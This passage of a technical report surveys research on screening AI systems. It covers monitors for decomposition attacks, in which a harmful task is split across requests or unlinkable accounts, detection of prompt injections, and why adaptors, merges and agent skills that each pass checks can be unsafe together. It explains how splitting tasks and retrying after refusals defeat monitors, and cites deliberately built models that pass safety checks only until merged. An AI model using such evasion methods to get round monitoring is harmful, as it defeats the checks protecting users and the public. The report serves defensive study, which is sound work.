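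In one test, with most of the models used as judges, these monitors also flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent was about to refuse. If an operator blocked users on the first alarm, some would lose access over requests that its own model was already going to refuse.

The same study found that how well a monitor detected prompt injections depended on what it examined. In a prompt injection, a tool returns text containing a hostile instruction, such as an email telling the agent to send someone private data. The user has done nothing wrong, so a monitor that looked for harmful intent in the conversation did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52. A monitor that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985 and was almost as good as the first at detecting split tasks.

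### Monitoring across accounts

A record for each user is less useful when one person has several accounts. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues therefore groups requests by similarity, whoever sent them:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests.
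3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests.
4. When a request looks suspicious enough, or a group has collected enough evidence, a language model reviews the related requests together.

The researchers split cybersecurity tasks into parts and hid them among ordinary conversations with coding and web agents. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system caught 81 to 87 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 percent of the attacks at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the ordinary monitor caught 55 percent, and the new system caught 66 percent with a false positive rate of 1.5 percent. The new system added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

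This is a real improvement, but it shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the harder test's exact false positive rate of 1.47 percent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed for a much lower false positive rate in *TwinGate*, without using account information. They trained a detector to recognise requests that serve the same hidden purpose even when their subjects differ. On their own test data, it caught more than 76 percent of harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

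### When a service cannot link the accounts

In August 2026, *TwinGate*'s lead author, Bowen Sun, and colleagues published a harder test. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can achieve when an attacker uses accounts the service cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere.

The researchers built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse to complete as a whole and that the attacker's own model cannot complete alone. The tasks require 365 pieces of functionality, each of which someone might want for an ordinary reason. The researchers therefore added 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and a large body of unrelated traffic. They considered a policy usable only if it wrongly blocked at most 1 percent of the matching harmless requests and at most 0.5 percent of the unrelated ones.

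Ten policies took part, counting one with no defence. The results below are for task families that the researchers had held back for testing, with one attempt at each part:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four policies, including TwinGate and a version of the 2026 grouping monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reading a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
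| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Language model comparing requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Record of which known pieces the service has released | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| The same kind of record, with perfect recognition of every piece | 0% | 22.3% |

Every policy met the limit for unrelated traffic, but the last four exceeded the limit for matching requests. The best usable policy stopped fewer than 3 percent of attacks. On 11 other task families, attacks succeeded at least 99 percent of the time against every usable policy, and always succeeded if the attacker could try twice.

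These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The grouping monitor and TwinGate had to distinguish attacks from other kinds of traffic, and the August study found that monitors can often do this. Five of its eight scoring methods separated requests for the relevant functionality from unrelated requests with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But when the researchers compared the attacker's requests with harmless requests for the same functionality, and removed an opening phrase that identified the harmless ones, every method scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so the monitors could not tell who would combine the answers.

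### Why better classifiers would not be enough

Sun and colleagues also calculated the best result any monitor could achieve under these conditions. To stop a task, the service must withhold at least one piece of it. If 10 other people want one piece and 40 want another, and the service cannot tell them from the attacker, it can keep wrongful refusals to a minimum of 10 by refusing everyone who asks for the first piece.

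Let D be the total of these minimum costs across all tasks, and B the number of wrongful refusals the service will accept on average. The lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task, if the attacker makes one attempt, is

**max(0, 1 − B/D)**

In the study, D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would require wrongly refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5 percent. A 1 percent limit allows only about 114 wrongful refusals, which can lower the attacks' success rate only to 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94 percent.

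This calculation already assumes that the service recognises every piece perfectly. The researchers prove that analysing the same requests further cannot reveal who will combine the answers, even if the service examines its model's draft replies or internal activations. If two sets of users send identical requests and only one set shares the answers, everything the service computes will be the same for both.

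The result depends heavily on how harmless users behave. If harmless users who want a given piece return through familiar accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the service can restrict new accounts. In the most favourable case, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt and wrongly blocked only about 0.8 percent of matching requests. The advantage disappeared when attackers could retry and use refusals to learn what to change. The service cannot tell from a refusal whether the person it refused was an attacker.

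Defence is also easier when few harmless users request the same pieces as attackers. When there was one matching harmless request for each attack request, the best usable policy limited attackers to a 40 percent success rate on their first attempt, but this rose to 84 percent by the fifth. A service can therefore expect monitoring to work better for unusual requests than for common ones.

### What defenders would need

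To do better, a service needs information that the requests do not contain, or some control over how people use the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest several possibilities:

- **Reliable links between accounts.** Identity checks, payment records or reputation could show that several accounts belong to one person. Credentials that preserve privacy might do this without revealing a name.
- **A cost for new accounts and retries.** Fees or rate limits would make it harder to keep trying until a request succeeds.
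- **Evidence of what happened afterwards.** A trusted report of how someone used the answers could tell the service whether a refusal was correct.
- **Limits on use.** The service could run sensitive tools only in a closed environment, or release some capabilities only to authorised users.

These measures all burden honest users somewhat. An identity check can exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a closed environment limits what customers can build. A service might reasonably reserve such measures for the few capabilities that would be most harmful in combination.

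The August study used constructed tasks and traffic, because public data does not show how often people share answers across accounts. Its percentages therefore do not estimate how often attacks succeed on a real service. The monitoring experiments also used text and software tasks, so their error rates may not apply to services that generate images.

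## Why clearing every part does not clear the whole

Even if a platform ran a perfect detector on every file it hosts, users could still combine approved files to make something the platform forbids. This is true for the same reasons whether they stack adaptors, merge weights or chain models.

### Training history and ability

Suppose a platform bans watercolours of lighthouses and has a detector that always recognises adaptors trained on such pictures. One user uploads an adaptor trained on photographs of lighthouses, and another uploads one trained on watercolours of other subjects. The detector correctly passes both. Anyone who loads the two together may be able to generate the banned pictures.

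A more accurate detector would not help, because the detector's results were already correct. Applying the same test to the pair would not help either, because the two training sets together still contain no watercolour of a lighthouse.

Let y(Δ) be 1 if the maker trained adaptor Δ on the banned category and 0 if not. Let c be 1 if a model can depict the category and 0 if it cannot. With θ₀ for the base model's weights,

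**y(Δ₁) = 0 and y(Δ₂) = 0 do not imply c(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) = 0**

How people trained two separate files is a different question from what the complete model can do. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they write that capability is "not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation".

A platform could go further and test what each adaptor enables when added to the base model, whatever the adaptor was trained on. That might catch an adaptor that was trained on ordinary pictures but restores a concept the developer had filtered out. But some abilities need two components that the base model lacks, so testing either one alone would correctly find nothing.

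### The non-compositionality theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) states as a theorem that two safe systems can be unsafe when combined. Spera describes a system by the capabilities it has and a set of rules for gaining more. Each rule lists one or more capabilities that together produce another. A system is safe if no sequence of rules leads to a forbidden capability.

The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule:

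```
Capabilities:   u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden
Rule:           u1 and u2 together give f

System A has u1:     it can reach only u1         safe
System B has u2:     it can reach only u2         safe
A and B combined:    they reach u1, u2 and f      unsafe
```

A bank deposit box works the same way. It opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key, so trying each key alone would not open it.

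No smaller example exists, because the proof needs two different safe capabilities, a forbidden one, and the joint rule. If every rule required just one capability, the combined system could reach only what A or B could already reach alone.

Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new. Similar results exist in formal logic, and security researchers have studied for decades how people can combine harmless privileges to gain a forbidden one. The theorem is still useful to a platform because it shows that components that each pass screening are not necessarily safe in combination. Inferring that every combination is safe requires a further premise, such as that no forbidden ability depends on components from different files. Anyone who relies on single-file checks has to defend that premise separately.

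The theorem only proves that unsafe combinations of safe parts can exist. It doesn't estimate how common they are, and it can't identify them in a real collection. With the complete list of rules, a program could quickly work out everything a given combination can reach. The designers of a software system might be able to write such a list, but nobody has one for the concepts in an image model.

### How real models differ from the theorem

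Spera's rules are all-or-nothing, while an image model may succeed at a task only some of the time. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied diffusion models trained on simple synthetic concepts. It found that progress in learning each concept had a multiplicative effect on a model's ability to combine the concepts.

Here is an invented example. A base model draws each of two unfamiliar objects correctly in 10 percent of attempts, and each of two adaptors raises the rate for one object to 90 percent. If the rates multiply, the share of images that show both objects correctly is

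```
Base model alone:       0.1 × 0.1 =  1 percent
With either adaptor:    0.9 × 0.1 =  9 percent
With both adaptors:     0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent
```

A platform that tested each adaptor alone and approved any with a success rate below 10 percent would approve both, although together they usually succeed. Interference between the adaptors would lower their combined success rate, but only severe interference would bring it down to 9 percent.

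Spera also assumes that adding a component never removes an ability, so every part of a safe set is itself safe. Stacked adaptors can break this assumption because one adaptor may suppress what another draws, as the fancy-cake adaptor did when it erased the man in the picture. Three stacked adaptors might therefore fail to produce a banned image that two of them would produce without the third, so even a thorough test of a large stack does not clear the smaller stacks inside it.

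### Evidence from software agents

The best evidence on how often safe parts fail together comes from software agents. Spera examined 900 multi-step tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6 percent contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needs several inputs together. These dependencies are usually harmless. In his example of booking a trip, the system can find the best price only once it has the traveller's profile, the available flights and the available hotels. The figure therefore measures how common joint dependencies are, not how often they lead to harm.

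Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Safe Skills Collide* that the theorem does not predict how often the problem arises in practice, and they set out to measure it. They studied skills, which are add-ons that give an agent abilities such as reading files or using the network. Of 1,520 skills from one public registry, 651 passed an individual check against ten forbidden combinations of abilities. An automated scan of all 211,575 pairs of those 651 skills flagged 22 percent because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

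Most of the flags were false alarms. After a human reviewer checked a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that about 18 percent of the flags were genuine, which would make roughly 4 percent of the pairs risky. A risky pair also did not make harm more likely in their tests. Six models given the same harmful request complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a flagged pair. The skills determined what an agent could do, but it tried only if the model was willing. An image model running on a user's own computer may have no comparable tendency to refuse.

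*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports actual failures in agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools as they work. In a simple illustration, one update adds Bob to a list of authorised users, and another adds a bank account that authorised users can access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

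The researchers kept only cases in which the agent stayed safe and useful with neither update and with each update alone. They then applied both updates:

| Test collection | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Eighteen sets of three updates also failed even though every single update and every pair within the set was safe, so checking every pair would have missed them. These sets made up 10.9 percent of the eligible sets in AgentDojo and 0.5 percent in Agent Security Bench.

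Nobody designed these updates to cause trouble. The rates varied about twelvefold between test collections, even among agents built on one model, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate for image adaptors. They do show that the problem occurs in working systems as well as in theory. People can also cause it deliberately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, built language models that each pass safety checks but fail them once merged.

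### Combinations the screener never sees

A hosting platform usually checks a file when someone uploads it, perhaps months before anyone combines it with another. At the time of the check, the other file may be on a different site or may not exist.

An online generation service is better placed than an upload check to screen combinations because it loads the components itself. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, studied records from Alibaba's commercial image service. For each job, the records list which adaptors the service loaded and at what strength. These details are enough to identify a stack, but an upload check at another company would never have access to them.

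In a chain of models, the gap in screening may lie between two operators. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examined protocols, the rules that agents follow when they use tools or pass work to each other. It modelled eight combinations of protocols, tested 43 security requirements and found 30 counterexamples, which are cases where a combination broke a requirement. Some of these failures were not visible in either protocol alone.

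The software that connects two protocols often makes the most important security decisions, but the security rules of the two protocols usually don't cover it. The paper calls such software "unowned responsibility points". An image pipeline can have the same weakness if one company checks the drawing model, another checks the editing model, and nobody checks what passes between them.

### Counting the combinations

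A platform that hosts all the adaptors could try to test the combinations in advance. With n adaptors, the numbers of pairs and triples are

**n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples**

The 63,288 adaptors that Africa and colleagues surveyed form about 2.0 billion pairs. Many of these pairs cannot be stacked because the two adaptors were made for different base models. The Flux adaptors alone, about 42,650 files, form about 910 million pairs and 12.9 trillion triples.

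At one second per test, one processor would need 29 years to test every pair of Flux adaptors. A thousand processors could finish the pairs in under 11 days, but would need about 410 years to test every group of three. These figures assume one test per combination, but users can load the same adaptors at many different strengths. Each new Flux upload would also add 42,650 pairs.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than computing time. If a test flagged 0.1 percent of harmless pairs, the platform would have about 910,000 false alarms to review, which would take more than 150,000 hours at ten minutes each.

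Civitai's collection is larger. Its LoRAs made roughly 24 billion pairs across all base models in May 2025, based on the count in an updated version of *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024).

### Why most pairs are irrelevant

Most pairs of adaptors are unrelated to prohibited content. Luo and colleagues removed files labelled as adult content from the collection used for Stylus. Of the remaining adaptors, 70 percent depicted characters or celebrities, 13 percent changed the style and 8 percent changed clothing. With that mix, about half of all pairs would combine two characters or celebrities, who may blend into each other. Many of the other pairs would produce only an ordinary character in a different style.

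People also use very few of the possible pairs. In the Alibaba records, which cover 24 days in late 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.6 percent of 68,195 jobs loaded more than one adaptor. Of the 874 adaptors in the records, 274 appeared at least ten times. These could form 37,401 pairs, but only 68 of those pairs (0.18 percent) appeared three or more times.

Stacking is much more common on some services. *SwiftDiffusion* (2024) reports that more than 90 percent of requests to one commercial service used two adaptors. Public evidence on which adaptors people combine is limited. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) found only one public dataset from a working service that includes adaptor information, the Alibaba dataset.

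Most pairs are irrelevant, but it is hard to tell which ones matter. Popularity is a poor guide because it reflects what ordinary users want, while one determined user is enough to combine a harmful pair, which may never appear in a service's records. Sorting pairs into broad categories still leaves too many to check. If Flux adaptors had the same mix as the Stylus collection, about 11 percent of the pairs, or around 100 million, would combine a character or celebrity with clothing, and nearly all of those would be harmless.

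Descriptions and fingerprints of single files can show what each adaptor depicts. To find the relevant pairs of adaptors, a platform also has to know which subjects it prohibits in combination, so it must start from its own content rules.

### What single-file checks miss on each route

| Route | What a single-file check sees | What it misses | Who could see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Each adaptor, with its base model | The joint effect of the adaptors at the strengths the user chose | The generation service that loads them, or only the user if the model runs locally |
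| Merging | The merged weights, if someone uploads them | What each source contributed, and how the sources' abilities interact | The maker, who knows the sources, and a platform able to test the merged model |
| Chaining | Each model's weights, unchanged | The requests, reference images and outputs that pass between stages | Each operator for its own stage, or one operator that runs the whole chain |

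## Screening merges and selected combinations

A hosting platform cannot test billions of combinations, but it can examine every merge that someone uploads, along with a limited list of adaptor pairs. It could follow six steps:

1. **Check the base model.** Confirm which base model the file belongs to and that the file changes it.
2. **Record the parents.** Store the hash of each file the uploader combined, and compare the uploader's account with the weights.
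3. **Treat every merge as a new upload.** Screen it in full even if all its parents passed, because their results do not predict what the merge can do.
4. **Recover the weight change.** Subtract the base model from the merged checkpoint.
5. **Run the detectors.** Use both the u₁ fingerprint and Gaussian probing, and read more than one output direction.
6. **Test likely pairs.** Choose a limited set of adaptor pairs and update it as new files arrive.

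Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on language models. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence on image models.

### Checking the base model and the size of the change

The two checks that Aharon and colleagues propose in *Audit Before You Merge* are simple. The adaptor's configuration file must name exactly the base model in use, and the adaptor's total weight change must be large enough to matter. They measure that change as

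**size = √(sum of the squares of every entry of s × BA, over all layers)**

where s is a scaling factor from the configuration file. The rank-1 adaptor in the earlier example has a size of 2.5 if s is 1. An adaptor passes if its size is above 1.0.

To measure the effect of these checks, the researchers merged four adaptors for Llama 3.1 by simple addition and tested the merged model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The unmerged model solved 70.7 percent. Accuracy fell by 21.7 percentage points when two of the four adaptors were faulty, but by 9.2 points when all four had passed the checks.

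Nearly all the extra damage came from one adaptor made for Llama 3. Adding it to the four sound adaptors cut accuracy from 61.5 to 38.1 percent. The other faulty adaptor had a size of only 0.02, and adding it made almost no difference.

Both checks also matter for safety screening. A result from a classifier for the wrong base model means little. Because the fingerprint does not depend on the size of a weight change, a file that barely changes the weights still produces a full-length u₁ that is mostly noise. A platform should record such a file as unassessed rather than safe.

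The size limit will need adjusting for image models. The sound adaptors in the study ranged in size from 1.07 to 16.62, so any limit between 0.1 and 1.0 would have led to the same decisions. Adaptors for a model with more layers could have a very different range of sizes.

Running the model briefly cannot replace checking the base model's name. On ten short prompts, the Llama 3 adaptor changed the model's predictions by an amount within the range seen with the sound adaptors. In image models, layer sizes can show that an adaptor was made for another model family, such as SDXL instead of Flux, but may not distinguish two versions of the same model.

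The researchers also checked 80 adaptors found by searching Hugging Face for two base models, and only six passed. Many of the others were made for another version of the model and may work well on it, so failing the check does not mean that an adaptor is broken. The result suggests that a platform should not infer an adaptor's base model from the file's title or search tags.

Aharon and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a harmful adaptor can pass both.

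### Finding a merge's parents

If a platform records the parents of each merge, it can find every merge that contains a file it later removes. Uploaders often leave this information out. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face document no parent, so a platform also needs ways to infer ancestry from weights.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful method for working out which of two related models came first, using a third model from the same family. Models fine-tuned from the same parent usually move away from it in different directions. The routes from one child to the parent and to a sibling, however, point in similar directions, because both begin by undoing that child's own training.

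The two-weight example shows the difference. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

```
From the base (1, 1):   to A = ( 2, 0)      to B = ( 0, 1)    cosine 0
From A (3, 1):          to base = (-2, 0)   to B = (-2, 1)    cosine 0.89
```

The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. The method found the original model in four of five families of diffusion models. Across the families, it identified the parent in 85 or 90 percent of parent-child pairs, depending on how the researchers measured agreement. It also placed merges of two related models below their shared original in about 96 to 97 percent of tests. The method helps a platform decide which model to subtract, but it does not identify which models went into the merge.

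Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the ingredients themselves. Their tool samples about half a million weights of each type, at the same positions in every model. If y is the sample from the merge and x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from possible parents, the tool looks for proportions that satisfy

**y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1**

In the two-weight example, the merge (2, 1.5) equals half of A plus half of B. A wrong set of parents could fit two weights just as well, but it should leave much of a merge with half a million weights unexplained.

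For one merge of three language models, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added random variation to the weights.

The tool also depends on a complete list of candidate parents. When the researchers left out one model's true parent, the tool assigned 44 percent of the model to a grandparent. In a separate test of whether the tool could recognise a parent, it made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a false match rate of up to about 3 percent.

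Other evidence suggests that merges keep traces of their sources. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) identified both parents of every merge in a small test with three possible parents, even after further fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that most fingerprinting methods still matched a Japanese mathematics merge to its three source models. Those sources share a base model, which may explain some of the similarity.

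A platform could use the uploader's declared parents as the candidate list. If those parents account poorly for the merged weights, the maker may have left out a component or fine-tuned the model afterwards. The platform could then run the fingerprint on the part of the weights that the parents don't account for. Nobody appears to have tested this on image models, so the platform should question the uploader about a poor match rather than refuse the upload.

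### Recovering the weight change from a merged checkpoint

Subtraction gives the total weight change only if the platform has the right base. Subtracting the wrong base adds the difference between the two bases to the result. The half-strength merge of A and B has weights (2, 1.5), and its true change is (1, 0.5). If the platform mistakenly subtracted (0, 3), it would get (2, −1.5), which has the wrong sign for the second weight.

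Many image checkpoints descend from earlier merges, so the platform may be able to choose which model to subtract. Subtracting the original base gives everything that later makers changed, while subtracting the nearest declared parent isolates the latest change, which may otherwise be hard to find among years of ordinary fine-tuning. It makes sense to screen both differences where possible.

Only the fingerprint needs this subtraction. Gaussian probing can run directly on the merged checkpoint because it measures the activations of a complete model. The classifiers for both methods were trained on single adaptors on an unmodified base, so the published error rates do not cover merges of full checkpoints, which may change every layer in many directions at once.

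### What the fingerprint shows when adaptors add up

A platform can calculate the fingerprint of a pair of adaptors without running the model. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) explains that the weighted sum of several adaptors exactly equals one larger adaptor. A program builds it by multiplying each B matrix by its adaptor's strength, placing the results side by side, and stacking the A matrices. Two adaptors of rank 32 give one of rank 64.

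Adding the B matrices together and the A matrices together would be a mistake:

**(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁**

The last two terms combine one adaptor's output directions with the other's input patterns. They do not appear in the model a user would run.

For a pair of adaptors, u₁ depends on which inputs each adaptor responds to. Suppose that in one layer the first adaptor pushes the output in one direction with strength 3, and the second pushes it in a perpendicular direction with strength 2. The table gives each output direction of their sum as two numbers, the part along the first adaptor's direction and then the part along the second's.

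| Cosine between input patterns | u₁ | Next output direction | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 and 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.91, 0.42) | (−0.42, 0.91) | 3.23 and 1.61 |
| 1 (identical) | (0.83, 0.55) | none | 3.61 |

Africa and colleagues prove the result for perpendicular inputs. The other two rows are this report's own calculations, and nobody has tested them on real adaptors.

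When the inputs are perpendicular, u₁ shows only the stronger subject and the second direction clearly shows the weaker one, so a detector that uses only u₁ would miss the weaker subject. When the inputs have a cosine of 0.5, neither direction matches a single subject, but the two directions together still contain both.

When two adaptors have identical inputs, their sum has only one output direction, a blend of the two subjects, so reading more directions cannot separate them. A classifier trained on single subjects might recognise the stronger subject or neither. If the platform suspects particular parent adaptors, it can compare the blend with their stored fingerprints. It could also train the classifier to recognise blends by using sums of harmless adaptors.

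The limited evidence suggests that input patterns usually overlap little. Li and colleagues compared the 16 strongest input patterns of each weight change in language models with a common parent, and found an average overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that two adaptors' weight changes were generally poorly aligned but became more similar in later layers. A platform should therefore keep the results for each layer and not assume that one row of the table describes the whole model. Image adaptors may overlap more if their makers used the same trigger word or similar captions.

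The number of directions a platform needs to read also depends on how many adaptors went into the merge. Africa and colleagues prove that, when all the directions are perpendicular, a subject is among the first k directions if fewer than k others are stronger. If a merge contains subjects with strengths 5, 4, 3 and 2, a screener must read three directions to find the one with strength 3.

Small additions do much less to hide a subject. Suppose a merge gives 90 percent of the weight to an adaptor with a single direction of strength 3, and 10 percent to one whose greatest strength is 2. A limit proved in the same paper shows that u₁ turns by at most about five degrees.

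These calculations describe only weights, and Africa and colleagues state that their proofs do not certify what a combined model can generate. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) tested image adaptors whose outputs were forced to be perpendicular, and concluded that this played only a limited role in how well they merged. A platform should therefore not clear a pair because its directions are perpendicular, or flag it because they overlap.

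### Predicting a pair's score from stored results

A platform may also be able to estimate a pair's Gaussian probing score from results it already has, without running the model again. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain their method with a linear approximation, in which a small weight change shifts the model's activations in proportion. Under this approximation, the shifts from two adaptors simply add up. A linear classifier preserves that sum, so if s is the classifier's score,

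**s(both) ≈ s(first) + s(second) − s(base alone)**

Applying the approximation to pairs is this report's own derivation and is also untested. Suppose the classifier flags any score above 0, the base model alone scores −1, and each of two adaptors adds 0.6:

```
First adaptor alone:     -1 + 0.6        = -0.4    pass
Second adaptor alone:    -1 + 0.6        = -0.4    pass
Both at full strength:   -1 + 0.6 + 0.6  =  0.2    flag
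Both at half strength:   -1 + 0.3 + 0.3  = -0.4    pass
```

The platform needs to store only one score for each adaptor and one for the base. It can then rank every pair by adding scores, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes even for hundreds of millions of pairs.

These must be the classifier's raw scores, because probabilities do not add in this way. The method for combining layers matters for the same reason. Joining the recordings from all layers into a single input keeps the scores additive, but averaging the probabilities from separate layers does not. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried both and found only marginal differences in performance, so a platform would lose little by choosing the additive method.

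The ranking is biased towards adaptors that nearly failed on their own. An adaptor that adds 0.95 needs a partner that adds only slightly more than 0.05, so it could appear in thousands of high-ranking pairs. A platform should limit how many times one adaptor can appear on the test list, and have a person review adaptors that repeatedly reach the limit.

The approximation also ignores interactions, which are effects that appear only when both adaptors are present. These may be what the platform wants to find. Evidence on how much they matter is mixed.

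*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the approximation. When two models shared a starting point but had learned different tasks, averaging their weights often produced internal activations close to the average of the two models' activations. This held for several image classifiers and for T5, a language model. However, the finding covers only mixes whose proportions add up to 1. Adding two adaptors at full strength moves the model twice as far from the base as averaging them does, so the finding does not guarantee the same accuracy in that case.

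In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that CLIP models, which match images with text, clearly depart from linearity. They added task vectors for eight image-recognition tasks, then repeated the test with a linear approximation of each model. The approximation lowered average accuracy from 71.4 to 57.1 percent for the smallest model and from 85.1 to 75.2 percent for the largest. Interactions between pairs of tasks were small near the original weights and grew when both task vectors had strengths above 1.

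Neither study tested diffusion models. Their results justify using the sum to decide which pairs to test first, but not to clear a pair without testing it.

Even a full probe of a pair of adaptors could miss an ability that comes from combining them. The method gives the model no prompt, while users normally combine two subjects by naming both in one prompt. The classifier was also trained on adaptors trained directly on the harmful category, and two adaptors that supply separate parts of that category may produce a different profile.

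A platform can measure these problems with harmless subjects. It could train a classifier to recognise adaptors specialised in watercolour lighthouses, then apply it to pairs that combine a lighthouse adaptor with a watercolour adaptor. It could test the ranking by comparing the predicted scores with full probes, then compare the full probes with generated pictures to see whether probing detects the joint ability at all.

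### The cost of testing pairs

If Flux's 68.7 percent share held across all 63,288 adaptors in the AI Security Institute's survey, there would be 43,479 Flux adaptors and 945 million possible pairs. This is slightly more than the earlier estimate of 910 million, which left out files with no identifiable base model.

A full probe with 1,024 noise samples and 30 denoising steps runs the model 30,720 times. The table assumes that one graphics processor completes ten of these runs a second, but the real speed will depend on the model and hardware.

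| Test | Noise samples | Model passes | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 945 million Flux pairs | 1,024 | 29 trillion | 92,000 years |
| All 945 million Flux pairs | 4 | 113 billion | 360 years |
| Each Flux adaptor alone | 1,024 | 1.3 billion | 4.2 years |
| 10,000 selected pairs | 1,024 | 307 million | just under 1 year |
| 10,000 selected pairs | 4 | 1.2 million | 33 hours |

Probing every pair is out of reach, but a hundred processors could run the full test on 10,000 pairs in less than four days.

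Using four noise samples takes far less compute, but it may be less accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured a 4.21 percent error rate on ordinary Flux adaptors with this setting. If pairs had the same error rate, 10,000 harmless pairs would produce about 420 false alarms.

As a compromise, the platform could test all 10,000 pairs with four samples each, then retest the 500 highest-scoring pairs with 1,024 each. The two rounds together would take one processor about 19 days. The platform should also retest a random sample of low-scoring pairs to estimate how many harmful pairs the four-sample test misses.

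An ordinary processor is enough to calculate a pair's fingerprint. At one second each, 10,000 pairs would take less than three hours. A platform could therefore fingerprint every selected pair and use the results as evidence alongside probing.

The platform would need to keep setting aside computing time to screen new uploads. Each new Flux adaptor creates more than 43,000 possible pairs, but the platform could rank them by their stored scores and probe only the top ten. Those probes would take one processor about two minutes with four noise samples, or eight and a half hours with 1,024.

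### Selecting pairs by observed use

One way to build the test list is to record which adaptors people already use together. A generation service has this information in its records, and a hosting platform can collect some of it from the metadata of posted images. The records may also include the strengths users chose, so the platform can test each combination at those strengths.

This approach produces a manageable list. The Alibaba records contain 68 recurring pairs, and one processor could run the full probe on all of them in about two and a half days.

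However, a harmful pair may never appear in these records, and new adaptors have no history. Lowering the threshold to a single joint use would catch more rare pairs, but not combinations that nobody had used on the service.

The platform can check its confirmed cases for signs of this failure. If outside organisations keep reporting pairs that were never on the test list, observed use is a poor guide to which pairs to test. Another sign is a large share of adaptors with no recorded use, because a list based on observed use cannot cover them.

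### Selecting pairs by content

Alternatively, the platform can start from its rules. Staff list the subjects that must not appear together, and software finds adaptors that supply each part. If the platform banned watercolour lighthouses, it would pair lighthouse adaptors with watercolour adaptors, whether or not anyone had ever used them together.

Uploaders' descriptions are often too incomplete to supply all the labels, so some should come from the weights. Africa and colleagues found that an adaptor's nearest neighbour by fingerprint belonged to the same subject category 89.6 percent of the time. A classifier needed about 80 harmless training adaptors per category to approach its best performance.

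Searching for unusual adaptors would not replace these labels. In the same study, a detector of unusual fingerprints picked out texture adaptors with an AUROC of 0.96 but did no better than chance for adaptors trained on faces of different ages.

A larger experiment gives weaker evidence than its size suggests. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, created 100,000 adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using a set of 50,000, they trained a classifier that identified which of ten general subjects an adaptor had learned, and it was right 93.3 percent of the time. But all the adaptors had rank 1 and the same training settings, which makes the task easier than labelling real uploads. Five simple statistics, such as the average and largest weights, were enough for 93.2 percent accuracy, so the classifier may have relied on a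 side effect of training instead of the subject.

Labelling errors build up when a platform combines labels. If it correctly labels 90 percent of the adaptors for each of two subjects, and the errors are independent, it will find only 81 percent of the relevant pairs. An adaptor that covers several subjects needs a label for each, or the platform will miss some of its pairs. The platform should also label what the base model can draw, since one ordinary adaptor may restore an ability that the developer filtered out.

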